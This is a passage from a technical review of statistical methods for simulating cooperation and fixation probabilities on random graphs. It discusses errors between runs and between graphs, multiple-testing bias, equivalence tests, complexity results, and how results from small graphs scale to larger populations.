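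Erovenko and Broom draw conclusions about the network families, but their cut-off accounts only for variation between runs, not between graphs. However, they drew ten new graphs for each parameter value, so a steady trend from m = 1 to m = 10 draws on 100 graphs and is unlikely to come from a few odd ones. The ten movement costs at any one m share the same ten graphs, so similar results across movement costs are much weaker evidence than similar results from ten independent tests would be.

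Isolated results are the most likely to change with a new sample of graphs. For example, the results on Barabási–Albert trees (m = 1) differ from those on the star at only one movement cost, and a different set of ten trees might not show this difference.

### Intervals from per-graph results

A simple way to include both errors is to treat each graph's result as one observation. The following numbers of fixations in 10,000 runs on each of ten graphs are invented:

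182, 231, 197, 224, 205, 188, 243, 201, 216, 223.

The ten counts have a mean of 211, so the estimated fixation probability is 0.0211, which is above the 0.02088 cut-off. Their standard deviation is 19.6, or 0.00196 as a probability, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.00062. The 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.0197 to 0.0225, and so includes 1/50. (The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from only ten observations is imprecise.) These data therefore support a claim about the ten graphs but do not yet support extending it to the whole family.

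This calculation uses the existing runs and requires only a record of which graph each run used. Erovenko and Broom's paper gives averages over the ten graphs but no intervals of this kind.

### Picking the best of eleven

Erovenko and Broom consider eleven mutant types, one for each staying propensity, and compare only the best with 1/50. They describe no separate runs for that mutant, so they apparently used the same runs to choose it and to test it.

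The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If all eleven types are neutral, the highest estimate averages about 0.0207, and the chance that at least one type passes the cut-off is 1 − 0.977¹¹, or about 22%. This chance is probably lower for most settings, because some types will be clearly worse than neutral and cannot realistically pass.

The study also needs 1,000 tests, one for a cooperator and one for a defector in each of its 500 settings. If every mutant were neutral, choosing the best of eleven would produce about 220 false findings that selection favours the mutant. The paper describes no correction for this.

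Most of the results are too far from neutral to be explained by chance. Defectors on the star, for example, have a fixation probability of 0.04, which is 45 standard errors above the neutral value of 1/50. Chance is more likely to change a verdict when the result is borderline, and the paper's headline thresholds depend on these cases. A family "matches the complete graph" only when the verdicts agree at all ten movement costs, so one borderline result on the wrong side can shift the threshold from, say, m = 5 to m = 6. On the complete graph, selection stops favouring a lone cooperator at a movement cost between 0.2 and 0.3, so similar networks will probably have borderline results near there. The thresholds are therefore uncertain, and a researcher could estimate their error by repeating the sweep with new graphs.

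One remedy is to raise the cut-off. It would have to be about 0.0213 to keep the chance of a false finding at 2.3% across eleven neutral types, and about 0.0220 to keep the chance of any false finding below 5% across all 11,000 combinations of setting, strategy and staying propensity. At 0.0220, a real 5% rise would usually go undetected.

Fresh runs are better because they remove the selection bias without making the test less sensitive. If the original tests used 100,000 runs for each of the eleven types, another 100,000 for each winner would add only 9% to the computation. A two-stage design that screens the eleven types with 20,000 runs each and then gives the best one 400,000 fresh runs could reduce the total from 1.1 million runs to 620,000 and halve the run error of the final estimate. The screening would sometimes choose a type slightly worse than the true best, which would make the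 final test slightly conservative. If the fresh runs also use new graphs, they remove any advantage the winner had from suiting the original ten graphs.

### A mutant that fails the test

The verdict "selection opposes change" requires both mutants to have fixation probabilities below 1/50. Erovenko and Broom describe only one test for single mutants, whether the estimate exceeds 1/50 by two standard errors, and they appear to classify any mutant that fails it as below 1/50. A mutant with a true fixation probability of 0.0205 would fail about four times in five, although selection favours it. To show that a mutant's probability is below 1/50, the estimate should be under 0.01912, which is two standard errors below 1/50.

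This matters because the complete graph is classified as "opposes change" at seven of the ten movement costs, so much of the reported matching consists of pairs of mutants that failed to pass. The paper's plots partly make up for this by showing a grey band two standard errors either side of 1/50. Readers can see which curves lie below the band, but the plots cover only selected parameter values and movement costs. The effect also works against the bias from choosing the best of eleven, which makes mutants look favoured too often. How much the two cancel out will vary by setting.

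The half-and-half test is better in this respect because it has cut-offs on both sides and a separate verdict, "neutral", for results in between. But "neutral" means only that 10,000 runs did not show a difference. Extra runs settled the verdict for Erdős–Rényi graphs at a movement cost of 0.9. Erovenko and Broom report no extra runs for Barabási–Albert graphs at the same cost, where the verdict stayed "neutral" and was therefore an exception to the match with the complete graph. The reported difference between the two families may therefore come partly from the number of runs.

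Adding runs only when a result is close also makes a false verdict more likely. If the true chance is exactly 1/2, testing once, then doubling the runs and testing again raises the risk from about 5% to about 8%. Hindersin and colleagues' stopping rule avoids this problem because it depends on the precision of the estimate, not on which side of neutral it falls.

### When are two graphs equally good for cooperation?

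Fixation probabilities can differ even when the verdicts match. A cooperator with a fixation probability of 0.022 and one with 0.060 both count as favoured. Erovenko and Broom report that lone cooperators do slightly better on random regular graphs with k = 6 than on the complete graph at movement costs up to 0.5, although all the verdicts match. Verdicts can also differ when the probabilities are nearly equal, such as 0.509 and 0.511 in the half-and-half test.

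To claim that two graphs are practically equal, researchers need to set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the smallest difference that would matter. They can claim equality if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With 100,000 runs for each of two families, the difference has a standard error of 0.00063, counting only run error, and the 95% interval extends 0.0012 either way. If the margin is 0.002, which is 10% of 1/50, an observed difference below about 0.0008 would be small enough to claim equality.

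With the illustrative spread between graphs and ten graphs per family, the standard error is 0.0011 and the interval extends at least 0.0021 either way, so it could not fit inside the margin even if the two estimates were identical. A study of this size could detect large differences between such families but could not show that they were equal to within 10%.

An interval can be entirely above the neutral value, entirely below it, or too wide to decide. Reporting the third case as "undecided" would keep readers from mistaking a lack of data for evidence that selection opposes change.

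### Using the same random numbers twice

Comparisons are more precise when both conditions use the same graphs. If two movement costs are tested on the same ten graphs, a graph that happens to suit cooperators raises both results, and the difference between them changes little. With a spread of 0.002, using two separate sets of ten graphs gives the difference an error of 0.00089 from the graphs alone. Using the same graphs for both costs reduces this to 0.00028 if the graph effects have a correlation of 0.9. Erovenko and Broom's design already has this advantage for comparisons between movement costs, but not for comparisons between families, because a Barabási–Albert graph has no natural partner among the random regular graphs. A graph can be paired with the version of itself produced by degree-preserving edge swaps.

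The same idea applies to individual runs, where it is called common random numbers. Two simulations start the mutant on the same vertex and use the same random draws to decide who dies and who takes the empty place. Under weak selection, payoffs rarely change these decisions, so most pairs of runs end the same way, and the few that differ show the effect of the change being tested. The program needs a separate sequence of random numbers for each kind of decision. Otherwise, one extra draw in one simulation misaligns every later draw.

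Pairing the game with a neutral simulation is particularly useful because the neutral fixation probability is exactly 1/N. If the neutral runs give 0.0204 at N = 50, where the true value is 0.02, the random numbers happened to favor mutants, and the researcher can lower the estimate for the real game to compensate. When the outcomes of the paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, the best correction removes 81% of the run variance. The method helps little under strong selection, where the paired runs soon diverge.

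### When exact calculation can replace simulation

An exact method has no run error, so the only remaining error comes from the choice of graphs, and all the computing time can go to covering more of them. McAvoy and Allen explain that under weak selection the size of the problem grows polynomially with population size instead of exponentially. The coalescence equations can therefore give the critical ratio for each of a thousand 50-vertex graphs.

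Under stronger selection, the number of equations grows with the number of arrangements of the two types. Ten vertices have only 1,024 arrangements, but 50 have so many that the equations can't be solved in practice. Symmetry can greatly reduce the number. For the reference graphs in their earlier study, Erovenko and colleagues needed only about 50 states for the complete graph and 100 for the star, but random graphs have no such symmetry. In *Exploring and mapping the universe of evolutionary graphs identifies structural properties*, Möller, Hindersin and Traulsen (2019) examined fixation on every undirected graph up to a certain size.

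Exact results can also be used to check simulation code, as Hindersin and colleagues do with well-mixed populations. The 50-vertex study contains a similar check at p = 1, the end of its Erdős–Rényi sweep, where the graph is complete. Its conclusions there match those of the 2019 study, which calculated part of the process analytically instead of simulating it.

### What complexity theory says

Could someone find a shortcut that gives fixation probabilities under strong selection for any graph? Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, show that a general one is very unlikely. They study birth-death updating and use standard classes of problems:

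- **P**: a computer can find the answer in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.
- **NP**: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **#P**: the task is to count the solutions to such a problem.
- **PSPACE**: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues prove that calculating a fixation probability to within a very small error is #P-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class #P. Such a method would also prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

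Their proof constructs a population from the problem of counting perfect matchings, which is known to be #P-complete. A perfect matching pairs each member of one group with a different member of another.

1. Residents never reproduce, and a mutant reproduces only while fewer than half the vertices it can reach are mutants. A mutant with two outgoing edges can therefore convert only one of the two, chosen at random.
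2. A branching tree of such vertices passes the mutation down one random path to a single leaf. Each member of the first group gets a tree whose leaves lead to its possible partners.
3. The mutation can reach every member of the second group only if all the trees happen to choose different partners, which makes a perfect matching.
4. Every matching is equally likely. The fixation probability is therefore the number of matchings times a known quantity, and anyone who could calculate it precisely enough could count the matchings.

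The proof requires extreme precision. For a constructed graph with 50 vertices, the error would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, while an error of 10⁻⁴ is usually acceptable in simulations. The construction also uses one-way edges and, instead of the donation game, a game in which mutants do badly against each other.

A stronger result applies when one graph determines who plays whom and another determines who replaces whom. Deciding whether the fixation probability is close to 0 or close to 1 is then PSPACE-hard, even when it is known to be one of the two. A few simulation runs would settle this for any population size, so the problem must be hard because each run can be long. In the proof, the population's evolution mimics a computer program that may run for an extremely long time. Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak also report in *The complexity of evolutionary games on graphs* that approximation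 remains PSPACE-hard even when every individual has positive fitness.

If mutants have constant fitness instead of payoffs from a game, and the graph is undirected, the expected length of a run under birth-death updating grows only polynomially with population size, so repeated simulation can approximate the fixation probability efficiently. *Fixation Maximization in the Positional Moran Process* (2022) extends this result to mutants that have an advantage only on certain vertices, with a bound on the expected length proportional to the sixth power of the population size. It is unknown whether an efficient exact method exists, even for constant fitness.

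The hardness results all concern worst-case graphs as size increases. They rule out a general formula unless P = NP, but they do not show that typical Barabási–Albert or Watts–Strogatz graphs with 50 vertices are difficult. These theorems do not cover Erovenko and Broom's model, in which individuals move, but its simulations finished, and sampling more graphs would not have lengthened the individual runs.

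## What small graphs show about larger ones

All of Erovenko and Broom's thresholds come from populations of 50. In the single-mutant test, they range from a mean degree of 6 on random regular graphs to 12 on lightly rewired Watts–Strogatz graphs, or from 12% to 24% of the population. One population size is not enough to tell whether the threshold depends on the degree itself or on the degree as a share of the population. With 1,000 vertices, the threshold for random regular graphs would be 6 if it depends on the degree itself and 120 if it depends on the share.

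### Number of neighbours or share of the population

A degree of 12 is about a quarter of a 50-vertex population but only 0.12% of a population of 10,000. The table gives the critical ratio in the donation game when the degree stays at 12 and when it stays at 24% of N, using the exact formula for random regular graphs under death-birth updating and weak selection.

| N | Degree fixed at 12 | Degree fixed at 24% of N |
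|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 45.2 |
| 200 | 13.5 | 91.4 |
| 400 | 12.7 | 184 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | about 4,600 |

As the population size N grows, the critical ratio falls towards 12 if the degree is fixed, but rises in proportion to N if each individual's neighbours remain a fixed share of the population. In this model, the number of neighbours determines how much benefit cooperation needs in a large population, but no benefit is enough once neighbours make up half the population.

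The formula also shows that the critical ratio is within 10% of k, the threshold in the simple rule b/c > k, when N is at least 22k − 20. That minimum is 46 for k = 3, 112 for k = 6 and 244 for k = 12. A 50-vertex random regular graph therefore approximates larger ones fairly well when k = 3 but not when k = 6.

### Repeating the simulation at several sizes

Most models have no such formula, so researchers have to rerun the simulation at other sizes. For random regular graphs in Erovenko and Broom's model, one series of runs would keep k = 6 at N = 50, 100 and 200, and a second would keep k at 12% of N, giving k = 6, 12 and 24.

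If the verdicts match the complete graph's throughout the first series, six neighbours are enough at all three sizes. If they match only in the second, the required degree grows with N. That would not prove that the share is what matters, because 24 neighbours might be far more than a 200-vertex graph needs. To find out, the researcher would have to find the lowest degree at which the verdicts match for each size.

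Path length is one reason to expect something in between, since short paths without a dominant hub seemed to fit the 50-vertex results best. The average path length in a random regular graph of degree k is roughly ln N/ln k, so keeping it constant as N grows requires k to grow too, but more slowly than N.

| N | Threshold if degree matters | Threshold if path length matters | Threshold if share matters |
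|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 6 | about 8 | 12 |
| 200 | 6 | about 11 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 6 | about 24 | 120 |

The predictions at N = 100 are so close that an error of one or two steps in the threshold could hide the difference between them. They are much further apart at N = 200, but detecting the same relative rise above 1/N takes about four times as many runs as at N = 50.

Other quantities in the model also have to be interpreted relative to N. In ten rounds of movement, an individual can visit at most ten new vertices, which is 20% of a 50-vertex graph and 1% of a 1,000-vertex graph. The complete graph also needs a new simulation at each size because, as Erovenko and Broom note, its cooperators resist a lone defector only in large enough populations.

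In weak-selection tests, the same w produces stronger selection in a larger population. On a large regular graph where b − ck = 1, selection with w = 0.01 adds about 0.005 to a cooperator's fixation probability. That is half the neutral value at N = 100 but five times the neutral value at N = 1,000. The weak-selection formula no longer applies at the larger size. Keeping N × w constant avoids this problem.

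For the other three families, a fixed construction parameter does not mean a fixed structure.

| Graph | Property | N = 50 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert, m = 3 | Typical largest degree | about 21 (42% of N) | about 300 (3% of N) |
| Erdős–Rényi, p = 0.122 | Mean degree | 6 | 1,220 |
| Erdős–Rényi, mean degree 6 | Expected isolated vertices | 0.08 | 25 |
| Random regular, k = 6 | Clustering coefficient | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
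| Watts–Strogatz, k = 6, β = 0.1 | Rewired edges | 15 | 3,000 |

Erdős–Rényi graphs become very dense as N grows if p is fixed. If the mean degree is fixed at 6 instead, practically every large sample is disconnected, so researchers can no longer reject disconnected samples and have to keep the largest component. On Watts–Strogatz graphs, path length depends more on the number of rewired edges than on β, so a test of path length should include a series in which that number stays fixed as N grows.

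### Graphs whose verdict changes with size

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies games whose payoffs change over time, and analyses the ordinary donation game as a baseline, using death-birth updating and averaged payoffs. One of the graphs it covers is the wheel, a ring with every vertex also joined to a central hub. On wheels of up to eight vertices, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is negative, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. On larger wheels the ratio is positive, so a large enough benefit does favour it.

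Solving the coalescence equations for the wheel shows that the change is abrupt. The table also includes the "ceiling fan", a star whose leaves are joined in pairs. For a fan with n pairs (2n + 1 vertices), Zhang and colleagues give a critical ratio of 2(12n − 7)/(3n − 8).

| Vertices | Wheel | Ceiling fan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6.3 | −17 |
| 7 | −31 | 58 |
| 8 | −329 | – |
| 9 | 58 | 20.5 |
| 51 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
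| 101 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Very large | 7.7 | 8 |

Cooperation can never succeed on a wheel with eight vertices, and on one with nine it needs a benefit of 58 times the cost. On a wheel with 51 vertices, a benefit of 9 times the cost is enough, so the two small wheels are poor guides to the larger one. Mean degree hardly changes with size, rising from 3.5 at eight vertices to just under 4 on very large wheels. At 51 vertices, the required benefit-to-cost ratio is within about 13% of its limit on both graphs.

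Graph size matters less in some games. In the snowdrift game on a complete graph, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical ratio of 1.5 at N = 8 and 1.28 at N = 50, and the ratio approaches 1.25 as N goes to infinity. In the donation game on the same graph, the ratio is −(N − 1), which is negative at every size.

Zhang and colleagues also find a case in which 100 vertices are too few for large-graph theory to hold. Two players move to a game with benefit b₁ if both cooperate, and otherwise they play one with benefit b₂. In earlier theory for large random regular graphs with pairwise comparison, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when (b₁ − b₂)/c exceeds 2, whatever b₂ is. At N = 100 and c = 1, the threshold is about 2 when b₂ is 2 or 3, but about 4 when b₂ is 100. The theory requires N to be much larger than both k and b₂.

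### Fifty graphs with nine or ten vertices

*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (Yu, Sheng and Wang, 2026) adds punishment to the donation game. Cooperators punish defectors with some probability, so a defector's payoff is uncertain. When choosing whom to copy, risk-averse individuals give more weight to the punished payoff and risk-seeking ones to the unpunished payoff. The critical ratio is lower when the vertices with the most neighbours are risk-averse than when they are risk-seeking.

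Yu and colleagues show this on three scale-free and three small-world graphs in the main text. In the supplement, they also check 50 random scale-free and small-world graphs with nine and ten vertices, but don't make clear whether that means 50 of each type or 50 in all. They calculated the ratios from equations, so the results have no error from random variation between simulation runs. If the order held in all 50 graphs of one type, probably no more than about 6% of the graphs that the same procedure generates at that size would break it.

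That is reasonable evidence about the direction of the effect on very small graphs, but weak evidence about scale-free networks, because degrees in a ten-vertex graph can only range from 1 to 9, and a hub with six neighbours is connected to two-thirds of the other vertices.

The paper's own formula for the complete graph gives another reason for caution. With the punishment settings used for the small graphs and neutral risk preferences on average, the critical ratio is

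6(N − 1)²/[0.1N(N + 1) − 6(N − 1)].

This value is −11 at N = 10 and −369 at N = 50. It becomes positive only at N = 58, falls to 141 at N = 100 and approaches 60 in very large populations. Punishment therefore makes cooperation possible on large complete graphs but not on those with 10 or 50 vertices. The effect of hubs could still be the same at every size, but results from graphs with nine and ten vertices aren't enough to show that.

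Larger graphs would take more computing. The equations follow up to four lines of ancestry at once, so there are 375 unknowns at N = 10 and about 251,000 at N = 50. A system of that size is still manageable when degrees are low, because each equation then involves only a few of the unknowns.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues generated 600 random regular graphs, 100 at each of six sizes, which is a better design for finding out whether size matters. The test concerns betweenness centrality, which measures how often a vertex lies on the shortest paths between others. The main text and the figure caption report opposite orders for the two critical ratios. Only the order in the main text fits the paper's conclusion that vertices with low betweenness have more influence.

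### A theorem about large random graphs

A proof can cover sizes that no simulation reaches. Adlam and Nowak (2014), in *Universality of Fixation Probabilities in Randomly Structured Populations*, study mutants with constant fitness r, where everyone else has fitness 1, under birth-death updating. In a well-mixed population, such a mutant takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N).

By the isothermal theorem, an older result, this formula is exact on any graph where all vertices face replacement at the same rate. Random regular graphs meet this condition, but most random graphs deviate from it slightly. Adlam and Nowak therefore prove a version that allows small deviations. If the total weight of the edges leading out of any group of vertices differs from the total weight of those leading in by at most a fraction ε, the fixation probability is within ε of the well-mixed value for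 every r.

They then show that large Erdős–Rényi-type graphs almost always come close to this balance. When p is fixed, the relative differences in degree between vertices shrink as N grows. With p = 0.3, the standard deviation of the degree falls from about 22% of the mean at N = 50 to about 2% at N = 5,000.

The theorem's error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N, multiplied by an unspecified constant and a power of log N. Even without those factors, the bound at N = 50 would be 0.14, seven times the neutral fixation probability, which is too loose to be useful. The theorem also assumes that p stays fixed as N grows, so it covers graphs whose mean degree grows in proportion to N, but not those whose mean degree stays at 6.

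Adlam and Nowak studied Watts–Strogatz and Barabási–Albert graphs only by simulation, using versions with one-way edges. The results came close to the well-mixed formula, although an earlier study had found some departure from it on scale-free networks. Adlam and Nowak say the scale-free case needs more work.

### Why constant fitness does not settle games

Unlike a mutant with constant fitness, which has the same advantage wherever it is, a cooperator does well only if its neighbours cooperate. Its success therefore depends on which individuals are neighbours, even when every vertex is replaced at the same rate.

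Under death-birth updating, two graphs can be equivalent for constant-fitness mutants but not for cooperators. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) proves that under weak selection, constant-fitness mutants have the same fixation probability on every isothermal graph as on the complete graph, apart from second-order terms. This includes a random regular graph with N = 50 and k = 6. In the donation game under the same conditions, selection favors cooperators on that regular graph only if b/c exceeds 7.58, and it never favors them on the complete graph.

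Even if a similar theorem held for games, we could infer little about sparse networks from the dense limit. If large Erdős–Rényi graphs behave roughly like regular graphs of the same mean degree, then with p = 0.1 the critical ratio would be about 125 at N = 1,000 and 1,250 at N = 10,000, so any given benefit would eventually be too small to favor cooperation. With mean degree fixed at 6, the ratio would instead settle at a moderate value.

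### Amplifiers and suppressors on up to 14 vertices

*Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2015) also studies constant fitness, but on small graphs. An amplifier of selection raises the fixation probability of advantageous mutants and lowers that of disadvantageous ones, compared with a well-mixed population. A suppressor does the reverse. Hindersin and Traulsen generated connected Erdős–Rényi graphs with up to 14 vertices and solved the equations for every arrangement of mutants, at r = 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

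Under birth-death updating, almost all the graphs with unequal replacement rates were amplifiers. Under death-birth updating, almost all the graphs were suppressors and none was an amplifier. Changing the update rule therefore reverses the effect of these graphs even without a game.

The fixation probabilities were calculated exactly rather than simulated because the differences between graphs are so small. On a ring of four vertices with fitness r = 1.5 and death-birth updating, the fixation probability is 0.3529, compared with 0.3553 on the complete graph. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 340,000 runs for this one graph and fitness value. The exact method is only practical for small graphs, since 14 vertices already require a matrix with about 270 million entries.

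In small populations, the well-mixed benchmark also depends on the update rule, and *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* gives the formula for each rule. With r = 1.5 and N = 10, the fixation probability is 0.339 under birth-death and 0.308 under death-birth, so comparing a death-birth result with the birth-death formula would make even a complete graph look like a suppressor. At N = 50 the values are 0.333 and 0.327, and in large populations they are equal.

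Adlam and Nowak's small Erdős–Rényi graphs were mostly suppressors under birth-death updating, which seems to contradict these findings. The likely reason is that they used one-way edges and kept graphs on which some vertices can't be replaced. When Hindersin and Traulsen allowed one-way edges, they too found many suppressors under birth-death updating.

The large-graph theorem is also compatible with the amplifiers, because most Erdős–Rényi graphs could amplify selection at every graph size while the amount of amplification shrinks towards zero. Counting amplifiers shows only the direction of an effect, so a scaling test should also report how large the effect is.

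A sample of small graphs tested at five fitness values revealed no amplifiers under death-birth updating, but it could easily have missed the transient amplifiers described in the 2019 paper. These amplify selection only over a limited range of fitness.

### Every regular graph with up to 14 vertices

When the number of vertices (N) is small, researchers can examine every graph instead of a sample. In *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, Richter (2019) examined every regular graph with 6 to 14 vertices and degrees from 3 to N − 3, under death-birth updating and weak selection. For each graph, he calculated how favourable every starting arrangement of cooperators is to cooperation.

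The next table lists his results for k = 3, converted to critical ratios, beside the critical ratio for a single cooperator, which is the same on every graph with a given N and k.

| N | Number of graphs | One cooperator | Best arrangement on the best graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | no b/c is enough | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Very large | – | 3 | 3 |

For regular graphs with k = 3, the gap in Richter's structure coefficient between the best and worst cases is widest at N = 10 and disappears as N grows. Enumerating small graphs therefore exaggerates how much the choice of regular graph matters in a large population with the same degree.

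Enumeration finds extreme graphs that random sampling would probably miss. At N = 14 and k = 5, just one of 3,459,383 graphs has the highest coefficient. If every graph were equally likely, 10,000 draws would have a 0.3% chance of including it. The best graphs with low degree consist of tightly connected blocks joined through one or a few vertices.

The number of graphs soon makes this approach impractical. There are 509 regular graphs with N = 14 and k = 3, but 21.6 million each with k = 6 and k = 7. An average over all 14-vertex regular graphs would mostly describe those two degrees, where each individual is connected to about half the population. Möller and colleagues also use a genetic algorithm to search for graphs with extreme fixation probabilities or times. This search can show which values are possible, but not which are typical of a graph family.

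### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours cooperation on this graph | An exact calculation, or enough runs on this graph, for a stated game, update rule, payoff count and start | Another update rule gives the opposite verdict |
| It does so on average over these sample graphs | Enough runs on each graph to separate the average from the neutral value | The result is within the run error |
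| It does so for the family at this N | Many independent graphs, an error that includes the spread between them, and a stated treatment of disconnected samples | The ten graphs drawn happen to suit cooperators |
| It does so for the family at any N | A proof, or results at several sizes with degree fixed and with degree/N fixed | The sign changes, as it does on the wheel between eight and nine vertices |
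| Hubs, clustering or short paths are the cause | Graphs that differ in that property and as little as possible in others, at more than one size | Raising p changes density, clustering and path length together |
| The result holds in real populations | Measured networks, evidence of how individuals change strategy, and experiments with several independent groups | People do not copy their most successful neighbours |
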